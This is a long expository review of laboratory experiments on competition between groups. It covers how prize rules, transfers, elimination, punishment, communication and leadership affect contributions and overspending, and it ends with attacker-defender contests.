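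Groups can also start out on better terms. In *Prior interaction, identity, and cooperation in the Inter-group Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cason, Lau and Mui (2019) had members of two groups play a coordination game with each other, which rewards players for making choices that fit together. The groups then played the intergroup prisoner's dilemma once. Cooperation between them was 42%, compared with 8% between groups that had not played the first game. A survey and an analysis of the players' chat messages both indicated that success in the first game had made people care more about the other group. Cason, Lau and Mui's earlier account of the research, *Identity, Bounded Rationality, and Coordination in the Inter-Group Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports a larger effect when the groups could also talk to each other before playing, with cooperation rising by 700%, to about two thirds of teams.

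A little concern for the other side can have a large effect because it changes which choice is best. Suppose each member of a group earns 20 if both groups hold back and 30 if only their own group attacks. If they dislike hurting a peaceful group more than they value the extra 10, they will hold back as long as they expect the other group to do the same. The intergroup prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance game, in which trust is enough to keep the peace. But groups that care about each other can still fight if each expects the other to attack, which may be why talking to the other group also helped.

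People's own communities can also encourage them to cooperate with outsiders. In Bougainville, Papua New Guinea, Koch and Kaiser (2025) had people play a social dilemma game for money with someone from their own community or another one. Only 17% cooperated with a person from another community when nobody was watching, but 70% did when an important member of their own community was watching, and they no longer favoured their own side.

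## How the prize rule changes contributions

When contributions make a group richer and also help it win a prize, the organiser has to decide which groups win, how the winners share the prize and who pays for it. These decisions affect how much people contribute and whether anyone ends up poorer.

In Puurtinen and Mappes's contest, the poorer group paid the richer one twice the difference in their earnings. Judging from their average earnings, the students contributed about 5 of their 20 units a round in the ordinary game and about 13 in the contest. Contributions fell over the ten rounds of the ordinary game but stayed nearly constant in the contest.

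After playing both games, the students also marked where their teammates in each game fell on a line between "collaborator" and "competitor". They rated teammates more as collaborators in the contest and more as competitors in the ordinary game. Burton-Chellew, Ross-Gillespie and West (2010), in *Cooperation in humans*, found the same change with a different prize rule. Cárdenas and Mantilla (2015), in *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance*, describe the prizes as ranging from 80% of a player's starting money for the best group to 10% for the worst. Players gave more when these prizes were offered. Those who saw their teammates as collaborators also tended to give more, with or without a contest.

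Students may have called their teammates collaborators simply because each teammate's contribution was worth twice as much to them in the contest. When a teammate gave one unit in Puurtinen and Mappes's ordinary game, each of the others gained 0.5. In the contest, each gained 1, because the unit also improved the transfer.

### Sharing a prize that one group wins

Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport gave the whole prize to one group and varied how its members shared it. In their experiment, 48 students at the University of Arizona played 80 rounds, joining a new group of four each round. Sixteen played an ordinary public goods game, and the other 32 competed for a prize of 208 tokens. Half of the 32 shared any prize equally, and the other half shared it in proportion to what each member had contributed.

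| Tokens given, out of 50 | Selfish prediction | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 0 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 13.6 |
| Prize shared equally | 6.5 | 29.6 | 21.1 | 24.5 |
| Prize shared by contribution | 45.5 | 41.2 | 40.1 | 39.3 |

Students who shared the prize equally gave three to four times the predicted amount, but their giving declined. Giving stayed high throughout when each student's share depended on how much they contributed.

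The reason is that sharing by contribution removes the chance to free ride on teammates' efforts to win the prize. Suppose a player gives *x*, the player's group gives *X* in total and the other group gives *Y*. The group wins with probability *X*/(*X* + *Y*), and the player then receives *x*/*X* of the prize. Multiplying the two gives the share of the prize that the player can expect:

*X*/(*X* + *Y*) × *x*/*X* = *x*/(*X* + *Y*)

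The group's total cancels out, so each player's expected share of the prize equals their share of all eight players' contributions, just as if they were competing as individuals. Teammates therefore compete with each other for the prize as much as with the other group. The high contributions under this rule provide little evidence about rivalry between groups.

Only one set of 16 students played under each rule, and the students in each set met each other repeatedly, so differences between the sets could also account for some of the gap. Sharing by contribution also requires someone to monitor what each member does, which Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport note is often impossible or too expensive.

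The experimenters supplied the prize, so the losing group did not have to pay for it, but it cost more than the extra contributions gained. Each token put in the pool was worth 2 to the group, a net gain of 1. Compared with students who had no prize, eight competing students created about 87 more tokens a round when the winners split the prize equally, and 206 more when they split it according to contributions. The prize cost 208 tokens in both cases.

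### Sharing rules when the spending is wasted

A rule that works well when contributions create value can waste money when they don't. Suppose two groups of four spend money on a lottery for a prize of 1,000, which the winning group divides equally, so each member stands to win 250. Selfish players would then spend 62.5 per group, or 125 in total. Rent dissipation, the total spent on a contest as a share of the prize's value, would be 12.5%.

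If the winners instead share the prize in proportion to what each spent, the eight players again compete as individuals. In equilibrium they spend 875 in total, so rent dissipation rises to 87.5%. Equal sharing prevents most of this waste because it gives players an incentive to free ride on their teammates, which proportional sharing removes.

An organiser could also split the prize between the two groups in proportion to what each spent. This would not affect selfish players who are indifferent to risk, because a guaranteed 60% of the prize is worth as much to them as a 60% chance of winning all of it. But the group that spends less would no longer risk winning nothing.

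### Prizes that every group can win

*Everyone is a Winner* (Reuben and Tyran, 2008) tested a contest that every group could win. Reuben and Tyran had 150 people in Switzerland and Denmark play ten rounds of an ordinary public goods game, in which each person had 20 points per round. In ten further rounds, they ranked five groups by their contributions. Every group that tied for first place kept all its earnings, and the others lost part of theirs. They tried three sets of penalties, each with different people.

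| Share of earnings kept by groups in second to fifth place | Average contribution, before and after | Average earnings, before and after | Players who earned more than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 6.3 and 18.4 | 23.8 and 24.5 | 70% |
| 50% for all | 8.8 and 17.4 | 24.4 and 24.0 | 56% |
| 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% | 10.0 and 13.7 | 25.0 and 24.7 | 49% |

The steepest penalties applied to groups of four with a marginal per capita return of 0.4. If everyone gave everything, all the groups would tie and each player would earn 32 points. A player who instead kept all 20 points would put their group in last place and earn 8.8, so full contribution was an equilibrium. Giving nothing was also an equilibrium, because all the groups would again tie for first place and a player who broke the tie by contributing would earn less. In practice, about three of the five groups tied for first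 place in an average round. The rule that halved every losing group's earnings had a similar result.

With the mildest penalties, a player could gain by keeping everything while everyone else gave everything. Contributions rose less than under the harsher penalties, and groups and individuals who had given relatively little before the contest still did so during it. Under the harsher penalties, people's earlier behaviour no longer predicted how much they gave.

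Despite the large increases in contributions, average earnings did not change significantly under any of the three rules, because the penalties destroyed roughly as much as the extra contributions created. The losses fell on a minority. Under the two harsher rules, the best group's average earnings rose from 27.0 to 30.4, while the worst group's fell from 21.8 to 14.2. With the steepest penalties, earnings improved over the ten rounds, so a longer contest might have left players better off on average.

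### Making the losing group pay

A transfer from one group to another destroys nothing. Guillen, Merrett and Slonim (2013), in *A new solution for the moral hazard problem in team production*, used one to make full contribution the best choice for every player. Their experiments in Sydney involved 632 people, who played ten rounds of an ordinary public goods game and then joined new groups of four for ten more rounds. In the main version of the contest, each player had 100 cents a round. If a player gave *g* cents, the player's group gave *G* in total and the other group gave *H*, the player earned

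100 − *g* + 0.5 × *G* + 0.75 × (*G* − *H*)

The last term is the transfer. It is positive for the group that gave more and negative for the group that gave less.

Giving one more cent costs the player 1 cent and raises *G* by 1, which returns 0.5 cents through the pool and 0.75 cents through the transfer. The extra cent increases the transfer the player's group receives if it is ahead and reduces the transfer it pays if it is behind. The player gets back 1.25 cents in either case, whatever the other seven players do, so even a selfish player does best by giving everything. If all eight players do so, the groups' totals are equal and neither group pays a transfer. Each player then earns 200 cents instead of the 100 they would have had if nobody had given anything.

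Contributions rose from 35% of players' money in the ordinary game to 81% in the contest. Among players who repeated the ordinary game, contributions fell from 55% to 51%. Guillen and colleagues also varied the size of the transfer. When each cent contributed returned a total of 0.9 cents to the giver, players gave 84%, even though keeping the money paid slightly more. When it returned 1.75 cents, they gave 96%. Contributions did not jump at a return of 1 cent, where giving becomes profitable, perhaps because many players also cared about their teammates' earnings.

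Making the losers pay mattered a great deal. When the experimenters paid the winners' bonus instead and the losing group paid nothing, average contributions reached only 64%, because many groups that fell behind gave up. In the last round, the lower-contributing group in each pair gave 23% on average, compared with 71% when losers had to pay. A group that is far behind has no reason to keep trying for a prize it will not win, but if losers must pay, it can still reduce what it owes by contributing more.

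People may be reluctant to accept a contest in which they could end up paying. Markussen, Reuben and Tyran ran an experiment in which players could vote on whether to compete, and the group that gave least in the competition paid the group that gave most. Cárdenas and Mantilla report that competition was very likely to win a majority vote, but that players adopted it less than half the time when groups had a veto.

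### Eliminating the weakest groups

Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, tested the threat of elimination in an experiment with 168 students at the University of Valencia. The students played in groups of four, with 50 units each a round and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. Some knew from the start that the lowest-earning third of groups would have to stop playing after ten rounds. Members of those groups would still receive 50 units a round for the next ten rounds but could no longer earn anything from a pool. Students facing this threat gave 92% of their money, compared with 35% in the ordinary game.

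Selfish players would have ignored the threat of elimination, because they would have expected the surviving groups to give nothing in the second half and earn 50 units a round, the same as the eliminated groups. Survivors could earn more only if they kept cooperating. They gave 62% on average in the second half and earned about 81 units a round, but with no further threat of elimination, their contributions fell from 85% to 28% over those ten rounds.

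Threatening individual players with elimination did not work. When Eckel and colleagues eliminated the lowest-earning third of players, regardless of group, average contributions were 36%. Players who give more than their teammates earn less than those teammates, so generous players were more likely to be eliminated.

### Ranking groups without paying them

Competition between groups may raise contributions even without a cash prize, if people just want their group to come out ahead. Stuart West, in *The Evolutionary Benefits of Cooperation*, calls it a very repeatable result that people cooperate more after hearing how their group scored against others, even when the scores do not affect their pay. Results from other experiments have been less consistent.

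The clearest support comes from Böhm and Rockenbach, who studied 216 students at the University of Erfurt. Students who saw another group's average contribution after every round gave about 40% more than students who saw only their own group's. They gave more when their group was behind and less when it was ahead, and the first reaction was about twice as strong as the second. Their teammates' contributions affected them more than the other group's did.

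But Guillen and colleagues found no benefit when they showed 72 people the other group's total after every round. Contributions fell from 41% to 35%, similar to the decline among players who repeated the ordinary game. In the experiment by Eckel and colleagues, students who knew they would learn their group's rank after ten rounds gave 42%, not significantly more than the 35% in the ordinary game.

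Rankings of individuals may work against rankings of groups. Cárdenas and Mantilla showed both rankings to 144 people in Bogotá, who played in six competing groups at a time. When the rankings didn't affect earnings, contributions fell over ten rounds from 4.5 of 10 tokens to 2.4. People gave more after their group ranked low but less after they ranked low as individuals. There was no comparison without rankings, so the rankings could still have slowed the decline. For the next ten rounds, Cárdenas and Mantilla doubled the top group's earnings and took all of the bottom group's, with smaller changes for the groups in between. Contributions then averaged 7.3 tokens.

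Individual rankings may also have affected another result that seems to support West. In an experiment Burton-Chellew and West published in 2012, people gave more when they learned how their group compared with other groups than when they learned how they compared with their teammates. The comparison with teammates may have discouraged giving, so the difference may exaggerate the benefit of comparing groups.

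### Rivals and fixed targets

When a prize goes to the group that gives more, people have both a rival and a threshold to pass. To find out which of these raises contributions, Jordan and colleagues ran four studies with 2,828 people recruited online. Each person was placed in a group of ten and decided once how much of 30 cents to give. Some had no chance of a prize. Others won 10 cents each if their group gave more than a rival group, which then got no prize. A third condition offered the same prize for giving more than an earlier group had given, and the earlier group lost nothing. In three of the studies, some participants had to beat only a randomly chosen number rather than another group. The table shows the share of their money that participants gave on average.

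| Study | No prize | Beat a rival group | Beat another group's past total | Beat a random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 65% | 70% | – |
| 2 | 54% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| 3 | 59% | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| 4 | 58% | 71% | 72% | 72% |

In the first study, with about 400 people, any mention of another group might have made people feel competitive, so Jordan and colleagues added the random number. They also told participants in the second study to expect a threshold of about 200 of the group's 300 cents. In the third study, they gave the same figure to people with no prize, to check whether the figure alone raised giving. In the fourth, they replaced the money with the title of "gold-star contributor". Any kind of threshold raised contributions in all four studies, and a rival never made a significant further difference. The combined studies had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of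 about five percentage points.

Rivalry did make participants care less about whether a member of another group won or lost money. People in all the threshold conditions cared more about their own group than people with no prize did, and having a rival did not strengthen this feeling. A shared target alone might therefore have led the students in the earlier experiments to see their teammates as collaborators.

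These results make it hard to attribute higher contributions to rivalry when a group wins a prize by giving more than another. They are less decisive for contests without a threshold, such as the transfer that Guillen and colleagues designed, in which every cent given counts equally whether a group is ahead or behind. In one version, contributors got back 0.25 cents through the pool and 0.25 cents through the transfer for each cent they gave. This total return of 0.5 and the benefit to each teammate were the same as in the ordinary game. The payoffs differed only in that giving now took money from the other group, yet contributions rose from 38% to 57%.

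Across transfer sizes, the contest raised contributions by about 41 percentage points relative to the ordinary game. Guillen and colleagues estimate that about 20 of those points remain after adjusting for the higher return on giving. The students in Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's experiment had also given more when their group faced a rival, with the personal cost unchanged and no threshold to pass.

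Jordan and colleagues' fourth study suggests a possible answer. If people will give more for a mere title, being ahead of another group may itself be a threshold they want to pass. Researchers could test this by basing the transfer on a fixed number, so that a group gained or lost money according to how far its total was above or below that number. If people gave just as much, the rival group would be unnecessary there too.

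Even if rivalry does raise contributions by itself, the extra giving may produce no overall gain. In Guillen and colleagues' version with a total return of 0.5, each cent put into the pool paid 0.25 cents to each of four members, or one cent in all. The eight players gave much more than before, but their combined earnings were the same as if they had given nothing.

The online studies are also limited because each participant made only one decision, for small stakes, and had no chance to respond to what a rival had done. A rivalry that develops over many rounds could have a stronger effect, although the extra contributions declined over time in the repeated team games that Bornstein, Winter and Goren studied.

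A fixed target also has a practical drawback, because someone has to set it at the right level. Guillen and colleagues point out that if a team earns a bonus only by reaching a certain output, one member's illness can make the bonus unattainable and leave the others with no reason to try. Under their transfer rule, the others would still gain from every additional contribution.

The table compares the rules by the share of their money that people gave without and with each one.

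| Rule | Experiment | Contributions without and with the rule | Who loses | Is a rival needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group wins and shares equally | Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport | 27% and 49% | Whoever pays for the prize | Probably not, if a fixed target can replace the rival |
| One group wins and shares by contribution | Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport | 27% and 79% | Whoever pays for the prize | No, individuals competing alone have the same incentive |
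| All groups can win, steepest penalties | Reuben and Tyran | 32% and 92% | Groups that fall behind | Unknown |
| All groups can win, mildest penalties | Reuben and Tyran | 50% and 69% | Groups that fall behind, but only slightly | Unknown |
| The group that gives less pays the other | Guillen and colleagues | 35% and 81% | The group that gives less | Not for the financial incentive, though a rival may add to it |
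| The weakest groups have to stop playing | Eckel and colleagues | 35% and 92% | The third of groups with the lowest earnings | Unknown |
| Groups only learn their rank | Eckel and colleagues | 35% and 42%, not a significant difference | Nobody | Yes, for the comparison |
| A group has to beat a random number | Jordan and colleagues | 54–59% and 71–72% | Whoever pays for the prize | No |

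## Punishment and communication inside competing groups

Groups in real conflicts rarely rely on the prize alone to get their members to contribute. Armies punish deserters, and strikers try to talk their colleagues out of crossing the picket line. In experiments, both punishment and communication work very well at raising contributions, but this often leaves everyone involved worse off. Neither method should work on selfish players, who would not pay to punish anyone and would break a promise whenever keeping it cost them money.

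### Punishing teammates in a contest

Abbink and colleagues had 259 participants compete for 20 rounds, either as individuals or in teams of four, in the contest where each member of the winning group receives 1,000 and selfish groups would spend 250. In some of the team contests, players could punish a teammate after each round, and every point they paid took 3 points from the teammate's earnings.

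| | Spending per team in each round |
|---|---|
| Prediction for selfish players | 250 |
| Prediction for united teams | 1,000 |
| Without punishment, all 20 rounds | about 1,035 |
| Without punishment, last five rounds | 642 |
| With punishment, last five rounds | 1,530 |

Players mostly punished teammates who had spent less than the team's average, and the members who spent the most did most of the punishing. Punishment made holding back unprofitable. A player who saved 50 points by spending less lost all of them if the other three paid a total of 17 points to punish that player.

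Without punishment, teams spent less than would have been best for their own members. If both teams spend 642, one more unit improves a team's chance of winning by enough to be worth 0.39 to each member. That is less than the unit the spender gives up, but it comes to 1.56 for the four members together. If both teams spend 1,530, one more unit is worth only 0.65 to all four. Punishment therefore overcame free riding, but it also kept teams spending past the point where another unit was worth its cost to their own members.

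Most of the damage falls on the opponents. The next table shows roughly what each player could expect to gain from the contest if teams at these two spending levels met. It leaves out the cost of punishment and assumes that neither team adjusts to the other.

| | Other team spends 642 | Other team spends 1,530 |
|---|---|---|
| Own team spends 642 | 340 | 135 |
| Own team spends 1,530 | 322 | 118 |

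A team that raises its spending from 642 to 1,530 against a low-spending rival wins 70% of the time instead of 50%. This costs each of its members about 18 points and each opponent more than 200. A team that judged itself by its victories, or by its lead over its rival, would see punishment as a success even though its own members were slightly poorer.

Punishment also costs money, for both the punisher and the person punished. With these costs included, losses in the experiment reached 869% of the equilibrium level, or about 2,170 points per team and 543 per player. Each player could expect only 500 points from the prize, so on average the players would have been better off without it.

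Only eight pairs of teams took part in each main version of the experiment. Players in the same pair of teams influence each other, so the averages are less certain than they would be if every participant had acted independently. The participants were students who did not know who their teammates were. People who know each other may be more reluctant to punish, or may find that a disapproving look is enough.

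### When punishment pays for itself

The same kind of punishment can benefit everyone in an ordinary public goods game, because the contributions it produces are worth more than they cost. In a game where each token contributed returns 0.4 to each of four players, every contributed token creates a net gain of 0.6 for the group. If someone pays 2 tokens to take 6 from a free rider, the group loses 8 tokens. If the free rider then contributes 5 more tokens in each later round, the group gains 3 tokens a round and recovers the loss after three rounds. In a contest between two groups, the loss is permanent because extra spending only changes who wins.

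This arithmetic also explains why punishment often fails to pay in short experiments. Puurtinen and Mappes note that the costs of punishment usually outweigh the benefits of greater cooperation, whereas the competition in their own study raised average earnings. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* also reports that the losses are sometimes larger than the gains, but that groups are likely to benefit if they interact for longer or coordinate their punishment. Coordination helps because several people who punish the same free rider separately may destroy far more than they need to. Punishment can also enforce norms that benefit nobody, such as the rules about sexual purity in some cultures.

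A team in a contest falls between these cases. Its members may sincerely see high spending as a contribution to the common good, and within the team it can be one. They punish free riders for the same reason people do in a public goods game, and the losses appear only when both teams are counted together.

Punishment has a better chance of helping when rival groups also produce something. In *Costly punishment prevails in intergroup conflict*, Mappes, Puurtinen and Sääksvuori (2011) set groups whose members could punish each other against groups whose members could not. According to the Max Planck Society's account, *Selfless behaviour brings success for all* (2011), the game lasted 30 rounds and the experimenters doubled whatever players put into their group's account. Members of the groups with punishment earned more, and their earnings differed less from one another, so generous members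 did not fall as far behind teammates who gave little.

A group that uses punishment can come out ahead of its rival and still be worse off than it would have been without punishment, as the example of the two teams' spending shows. But coming out ahead may be what matters in the long run if successful groups displace or absorb unsuccessful ones. Mappes, Puurtinen and Sääksvuori propose that conflict between groups could explain how the willingness to punish evolved, since the costs of punishment often cancel out its benefits in experiments with isolated groups.

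### Whether a rival makes people punish more

If punishment evolved because it helped groups to compete, people should use it more when their group has a rival. Mappes and colleagues found that players became more willing to punish as competition between groups grew tighter. Without a rival, members tended to wait for somebody else to bear the cost, but in competing groups they punished quickly. Part of this could be strategic, because in a 30-round game a player who punishes a free rider early may benefit from that person's contributions for many rounds.

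Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, removed that incentive by having people decide once whether to contribute and then once how much to punish. They placed Dutch students in groups of six online and analysed the decisions of 122 of them. Each student could keep €2 or contribute it, and each contribution paid €0.60 to every member of the group. Some groups played the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, where a contribution also took €0.60 from each of six opponents. The others had no opponents and played for either lower or higher payoffs. Every €0.10 a student then spent on punishment took €0.30 from a group member.

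| | No rival, lower payoffs | No rival, higher payoffs | Rival group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who contributed | 40% | 43% | 53% |
| Average spent on punishing non-contributors | €0.17 | €0.17 | €0.39 |
| Average spent on punishing contributors | €0.04 | €0.07 | €0.07 |

Students with a rival spent more than twice as much as other students on punishing non-contributors, but no more on punishing contributors. Rivalry seems to have made them stricter about free riding without making them more aggressive towards teammates in general. The evidence is not strong, because the difference fell just short of statistical significance once Rebers and Koopmans allowed for the fact that students in the same group were reacting to the same contributions. The difference in contributions was not significant either, although in a smaller pilot without punishment, 70% contributed when they faced a rival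 and fewer than 40% when they did not.

Students' expectations of their teammates mattered more than the rival did. For every extra 10 cents they thought others would spend on punishment, students without a rival spent about 5 cents more on punishing non-contributors, and students with a rival spent about 8 cents more. Rebers and Koopmans conclude that this stronger reaction accounts for the whole effect of competition. If so, a rival would have little effect in a group whose members expect nobody to punish. But the students reported their expectations after they had punished, so some may have assumed that others had done the same.

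Some people instead cooperate less with their partners when cooperation harms a rival group. Tan and Bolle (2023), in *Intragroup punishment and intergroup conflict aversion weaken intragroup cooperation*, found this in repeated games, even where cooperating would have increased the two groups' combined total. They behaved similarly to the men in Halevy's experiments who kept their tokens when they could help teammates only by harming others. A teammate who sees only contributions cannot tell people who object to the fight from free riders, so both can expect punishment.

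### Talking with teammates

Talk costs much less than punishment, and in a single group it nearly eliminates free riding. Goren and Bornstein attribute this to two effects found in earlier research. Discussion makes people think of themselves as a group, and it lets them make promises, which they tend to keep if they believe the others will.

In their own experiment, where players could not contact the other team, talking to each other made teammates act almost in unison. Players who could talk contributed 8% of the time after a round in which neither teammate had contributed, but 91% of the time after both had. Without talk, the figures were 20% and 34%. A team that acts together can fight much harder, and it can also make a peace offer that its opponents can recognise.

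The teams took time to discover the second possibility. They had six minutes to talk before the first round and one or two minutes before each later one, and at first they used this time mainly to get everyone to contribute. The sharp split between peaceful and competitive pairs did not appear until about the sixteenth round.

Recordings of the discussions help explain the difference. In at least three of the four pairs that made peace, both teams had explicitly discussed how everyone would gain if nobody contributed. (Faulty equipment destroyed one team's recordings in the fourth.) Both teams did so in only one of the other six pairs. Members of the peaceful teams also said more often that their opponents must have worked this out too, making such remarks 3.4 times per team in the first half of the game, compared with 0.8 times in the most competitive pairs.

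A team willing to make a truce could still fail if its opponents did not respond. In the most competitive pairs, players contributed 87% of the time even after a round in which nobody on the other side contributed. In another pair, each team cut its contributors to one, but this partial truce eventually broke down and the game ended in an all-out fight.

Goren and Bornstein did not tell players how many rounds there would be, so teams always had a reason to keep a truce. A truce is also easy to keep in this game once both teams want one, because members earn more for themselves by holding back.

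A lottery contest lacks this advantage, because any member can profit by breaking a truce. Unsurprisingly, then, talk within groups makes contests worse. Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012), in *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, found that people in a repeated contest spent significantly more when they could talk only to members of their own group than when they could not communicate at all.

Timothy Cason, Roman Sheremeta and Jingjing Zhang found the same in a 2012 experiment with a weakest-link contest, as Sheremeta reports in his review. In such a contest, a group's strength equals the lowest amount that any member spends. Anything a player spends above that amount is wasted, so players who doubt their teammates have good reason to spend little. Because talking removes this doubt, the groups coordinated better, but they then competed so hard that everyone earned less.

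The same three researchers later let groups choose whether to communicate, and groups consistently chose to do so even though it reduced their earnings. Each group has a reason to communicate, because whatever the other side does, it loses nothing by being able to coordinate and may gain an advantage. When both groups reason this way, they spend more fighting each other. Understanding this may not be enough for groups to avoid the loss, since a group that gave up talking would face a better organised opponent.

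### Talking to the other side

Letting rival groups talk to each other reverses the effect. When Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori allowed communication both within and between groups, spending fell below its level with no communication. The groups avoided conflict by taking turns winning.

Turn-taking solves the problem that makes a simple truce unstable. Suppose the prize is 1,000 per member, one group spends a single unit in odd rounds, the other does so in even rounds, and each spends nothing otherwise. The group whose turn it is always wins, and every player gains almost 500 a round on average, compared with 437.5 in equilibrium and 340 if both groups spend 642. The players also don't have to divide the prize, which would be impossible for something like control of a government.

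Taking turns depends on trust, because the group that is supposed to lose could spend a little and take the prize. The main deterrent is the other group's response in later rounds, which is absent in the last round. Selfish players who foresaw this would not keep the agreement in earlier rounds either. The contest in Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori's experiment had a limited number of rounds, so the groups that took turns did better than selfish players could have. Groups that meet only once, or that could destroy each other with a single victory, cannot take turns.

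Talk between groups also reduced or ended the fighting in weakest-link contests, according to Sheremeta. His review lists other methods that have worked between individuals, including side payments, mediation and commitments that are costly to break. When he wrote it in 2015, communication was the only method researchers had tested in group contests.

Communication seems to help less when groups leave it to their leaders, as they often do. Heine and Riedl (2026), in *Let's (not) escalate this! Leadership and communication in a group contest*, compared leaders who set an example with leaders who could reward followers from the prize. In most cases, groups with leaders spent more than groups without. Leaders who controlled the prize gave larger shares to followers who had invested more, and followers responded by investing more. This has much the same effect as sharing a prize in proportion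 to contributions.

When Heine and Riedl let the two leaders talk to each other, spending fell if the leaders led by example but not if they distributed rewards. This may be because a leader who sets an example can keep a promise of restraint by visibly spending less, while a leader who rewards effort gives each follower a private reason to keep spending, whatever the leaders agree. Heine and Riedl conclude that, overall, leaders do not solve the problem of overspending.

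The leaders' incentives may also matter. Sheremeta describes a 2014 experiment by Gerald Eisenkopf in which some leaders profited from high effort by their group, some from low effort, and some received a fixed payment. Groups spent the most under leaders who gained from high effort and the least under leaders who gained from low effort. Members were most willing to follow the advice of leaders on fixed pay.

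### Why groups overspend

Punishment and talk raise spending that is already far above the selfish prediction. Some of the excess is probably error. The equilibrium is only 62.5 per player in a team of four, and nobody can spend less than zero, so mistakes are more likely to be too high than too low. Mistakes also add up within a team. If every player spends 100 too much by mistake, a team of four overspends by 400, compared with 100 for a person competing alone. Error would also explain why spending without punishment fell as players gained experience. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that almost 80% of people in a typical contest between individuals spend more than predicted. He argues that impulsiveness may be one of the most important reasons, based on a test of whether people stop to question an answer that first seems right.

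People also enjoy winning. Sheremeta showed this by having the same people compete for a cash prize and then for no prize. Those who spent money just to win also spent more when there was a prize. Suppose the pleasure of winning adds some amount to the value each player places on the prize of 1,000. That pleasure would have to be worth 720 to explain the 72% by which individuals typically overspend in contests against each other. It would have to be worth nearly 1,570 to each team member, more than the prize itself, to explain why teams spent 642 in the last five rounds without punishment.

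Concern for teammates could close that gap. If players value victory at 720, like the individuals, they would need to value 1,000 for a teammate as much as about 280 for themselves. That is modest for public goods experiments, where people regularly give up money for strangers. A shared identity could strengthen this concern. In *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment*, Goette, Huffman and colleagues (2010) studied 525 Swiss Army officers whom the army had randomly assigned to platoons. Even without competition between platoons, the officers cooperated more with members of their own platoon.

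None of this requires hostility towards the other team, and Sheremeta's 2015 review found such hostility less common in experiments than kindness to teammates. The explanations are hard to separate, though, because belonging to a group may itself make people keener to win or to finish ahead.

The 1,530 that teams spent under the threat of punishment is the hardest figure to explain by loyalty. A perfectly united team that cared only about its own earnings would have spent 1,000, and one that wanted the largest possible lead over its rival would have spent 2,000. The players may have wanted to beat their opponents as well as earn money, but the way they punished could have produced the same result even if they didn't. If teammates punish whoever spends less than the average, each player tries to stay above it, and the average rises. Even players who think the team already spends too much then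 have a selfish reason to spend more.

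## When one group attacks and the other defends

In the contests described so far, both groups compete for the same prize under the same rules. A player may spend money to win the prize or out of fear of what happens if the other side gets it, and we can't tell which from the amount spent. In many real conflicts, such as a rebellion against a government or a hostile takeover of a company, one side wants to take something the other already has, so the two sides have opposite reasons to fight.

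*Revisiting the form and function of conflict* (De Dreu and Gross, 2019) describes conflicts between an attacker and a defender as a mixture of two games. The attacker is driven by greed, as in chicken, and the defender by fear, as in an assurance game. The defender should match the attacker, because defence is vital during an attack and a waste of money otherwise. The attacker should strike when defences are low and hold back when they are high.

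### Three attackers against three defenders

In *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a contest in which attackers can only take and defenders can only protect what they have. Three attackers face three defenders. Each player starts every round with 20 units and privately decides how much to contribute to their group's pool. Nobody gets a contribution back. If the attackers contribute more in total than the defenders, they take everything the defenders have left and divide it equally. If the totals are equal or the defenders contribute more, all six players keep what they did not contribute.

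Suppose the attackers contribute 14 units in total and the defenders 12. The attackers win the defenders' remaining 48 units, or 16 each. The last column shows the outcome if the third defender had given 5 units instead of 3.

| Player | Contribution | Earnings | Earnings if the third defender gives 2 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker | 8 | 28 | 12 |
| Second attacker | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| Third attacker | 0 | 36 | 20 |
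| First defender | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Second defender | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Third defender | 3 | 0 | 15 |

Free riding is safe for attackers, because an attacker who gives nothing always ends up with at least 20 and earns the most of the three whether the attack succeeds or fails. A defender who gives nothing can lose everything. De Dreu and colleagues calculated an equilibrium in which players vary their contributions unpredictably. In this equilibrium, an attacker gives nothing in 53% of rounds and a defender in 1%, and attacks succeed 32% of the time.

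The experiments involved 276 people in 46 pairs of groups, who played five rounds under these rules and five under altered ones. In the ordinary rounds, attackers won 22.5% of the time. They gave about 7.7 units each on average, and defenders about 10.6. Contributions varied more within attacking groups than within defending ones.

Attackers appear to have given more than selfish players would have, although De Dreu and colleagues conclude that they gave less. The averages they predict for selfish players, 10.15 for attackers and 9.77 for defenders, appear to be totals for a group of three, since the probabilities they list imply only about 3.4 and 3.3 units per player. If so, attackers gave more than twice the predicted amount and defenders more than three times. Both sides overspent, as people do in other contests, and attackers lost more often than predicted because defenders overspent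 by more.

### Willingness and coordination

Attacks could fail because too few members are willing to contribute, or because members do not contribute at the same time. De Dreu and colleagues tested the first explanation by letting 144 of the participants punish their teammates. Punishment had sharply increased spending in contests with equal roles. Here, the share of attackers who gave nothing fell from 23% to 13%, and attackers gave more on average, while defenders' contributions did not change significantly. But attackers won only about 24% of rounds, and they ended up with an average of 14.2 units instead of 15.3, even before subtracting the cost of punishment.

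The other 132 participants played some rounds in which group members decided one after another, in random order, and saw what their teammates had already given. Contributions did not change significantly, but attackers won 35% of these rounds, compared with 20% when everyone decided at once. Their average earnings rose from 13.5 to 14.8 units, while defenders' earnings fell from 6.7 to 5.7.

Attackers can win more often without spending more. Suppose, for example, that the defenders contribute a total of 30 units in every round.

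| What the three attackers do | Average contribution per attacker | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives 12 in a random half of rounds, independently of the others | 6 | 12.5% |
| All three give 12 in the same half of rounds | 6 | 50% |
| Each gives 8 in every round | 8 | None |

Punishment can push a group towards an outcome where everyone contributes but the total is never enough. When members decide in turn, the later ones can join an attack if they see a large contribution and save their money if they see a small one.

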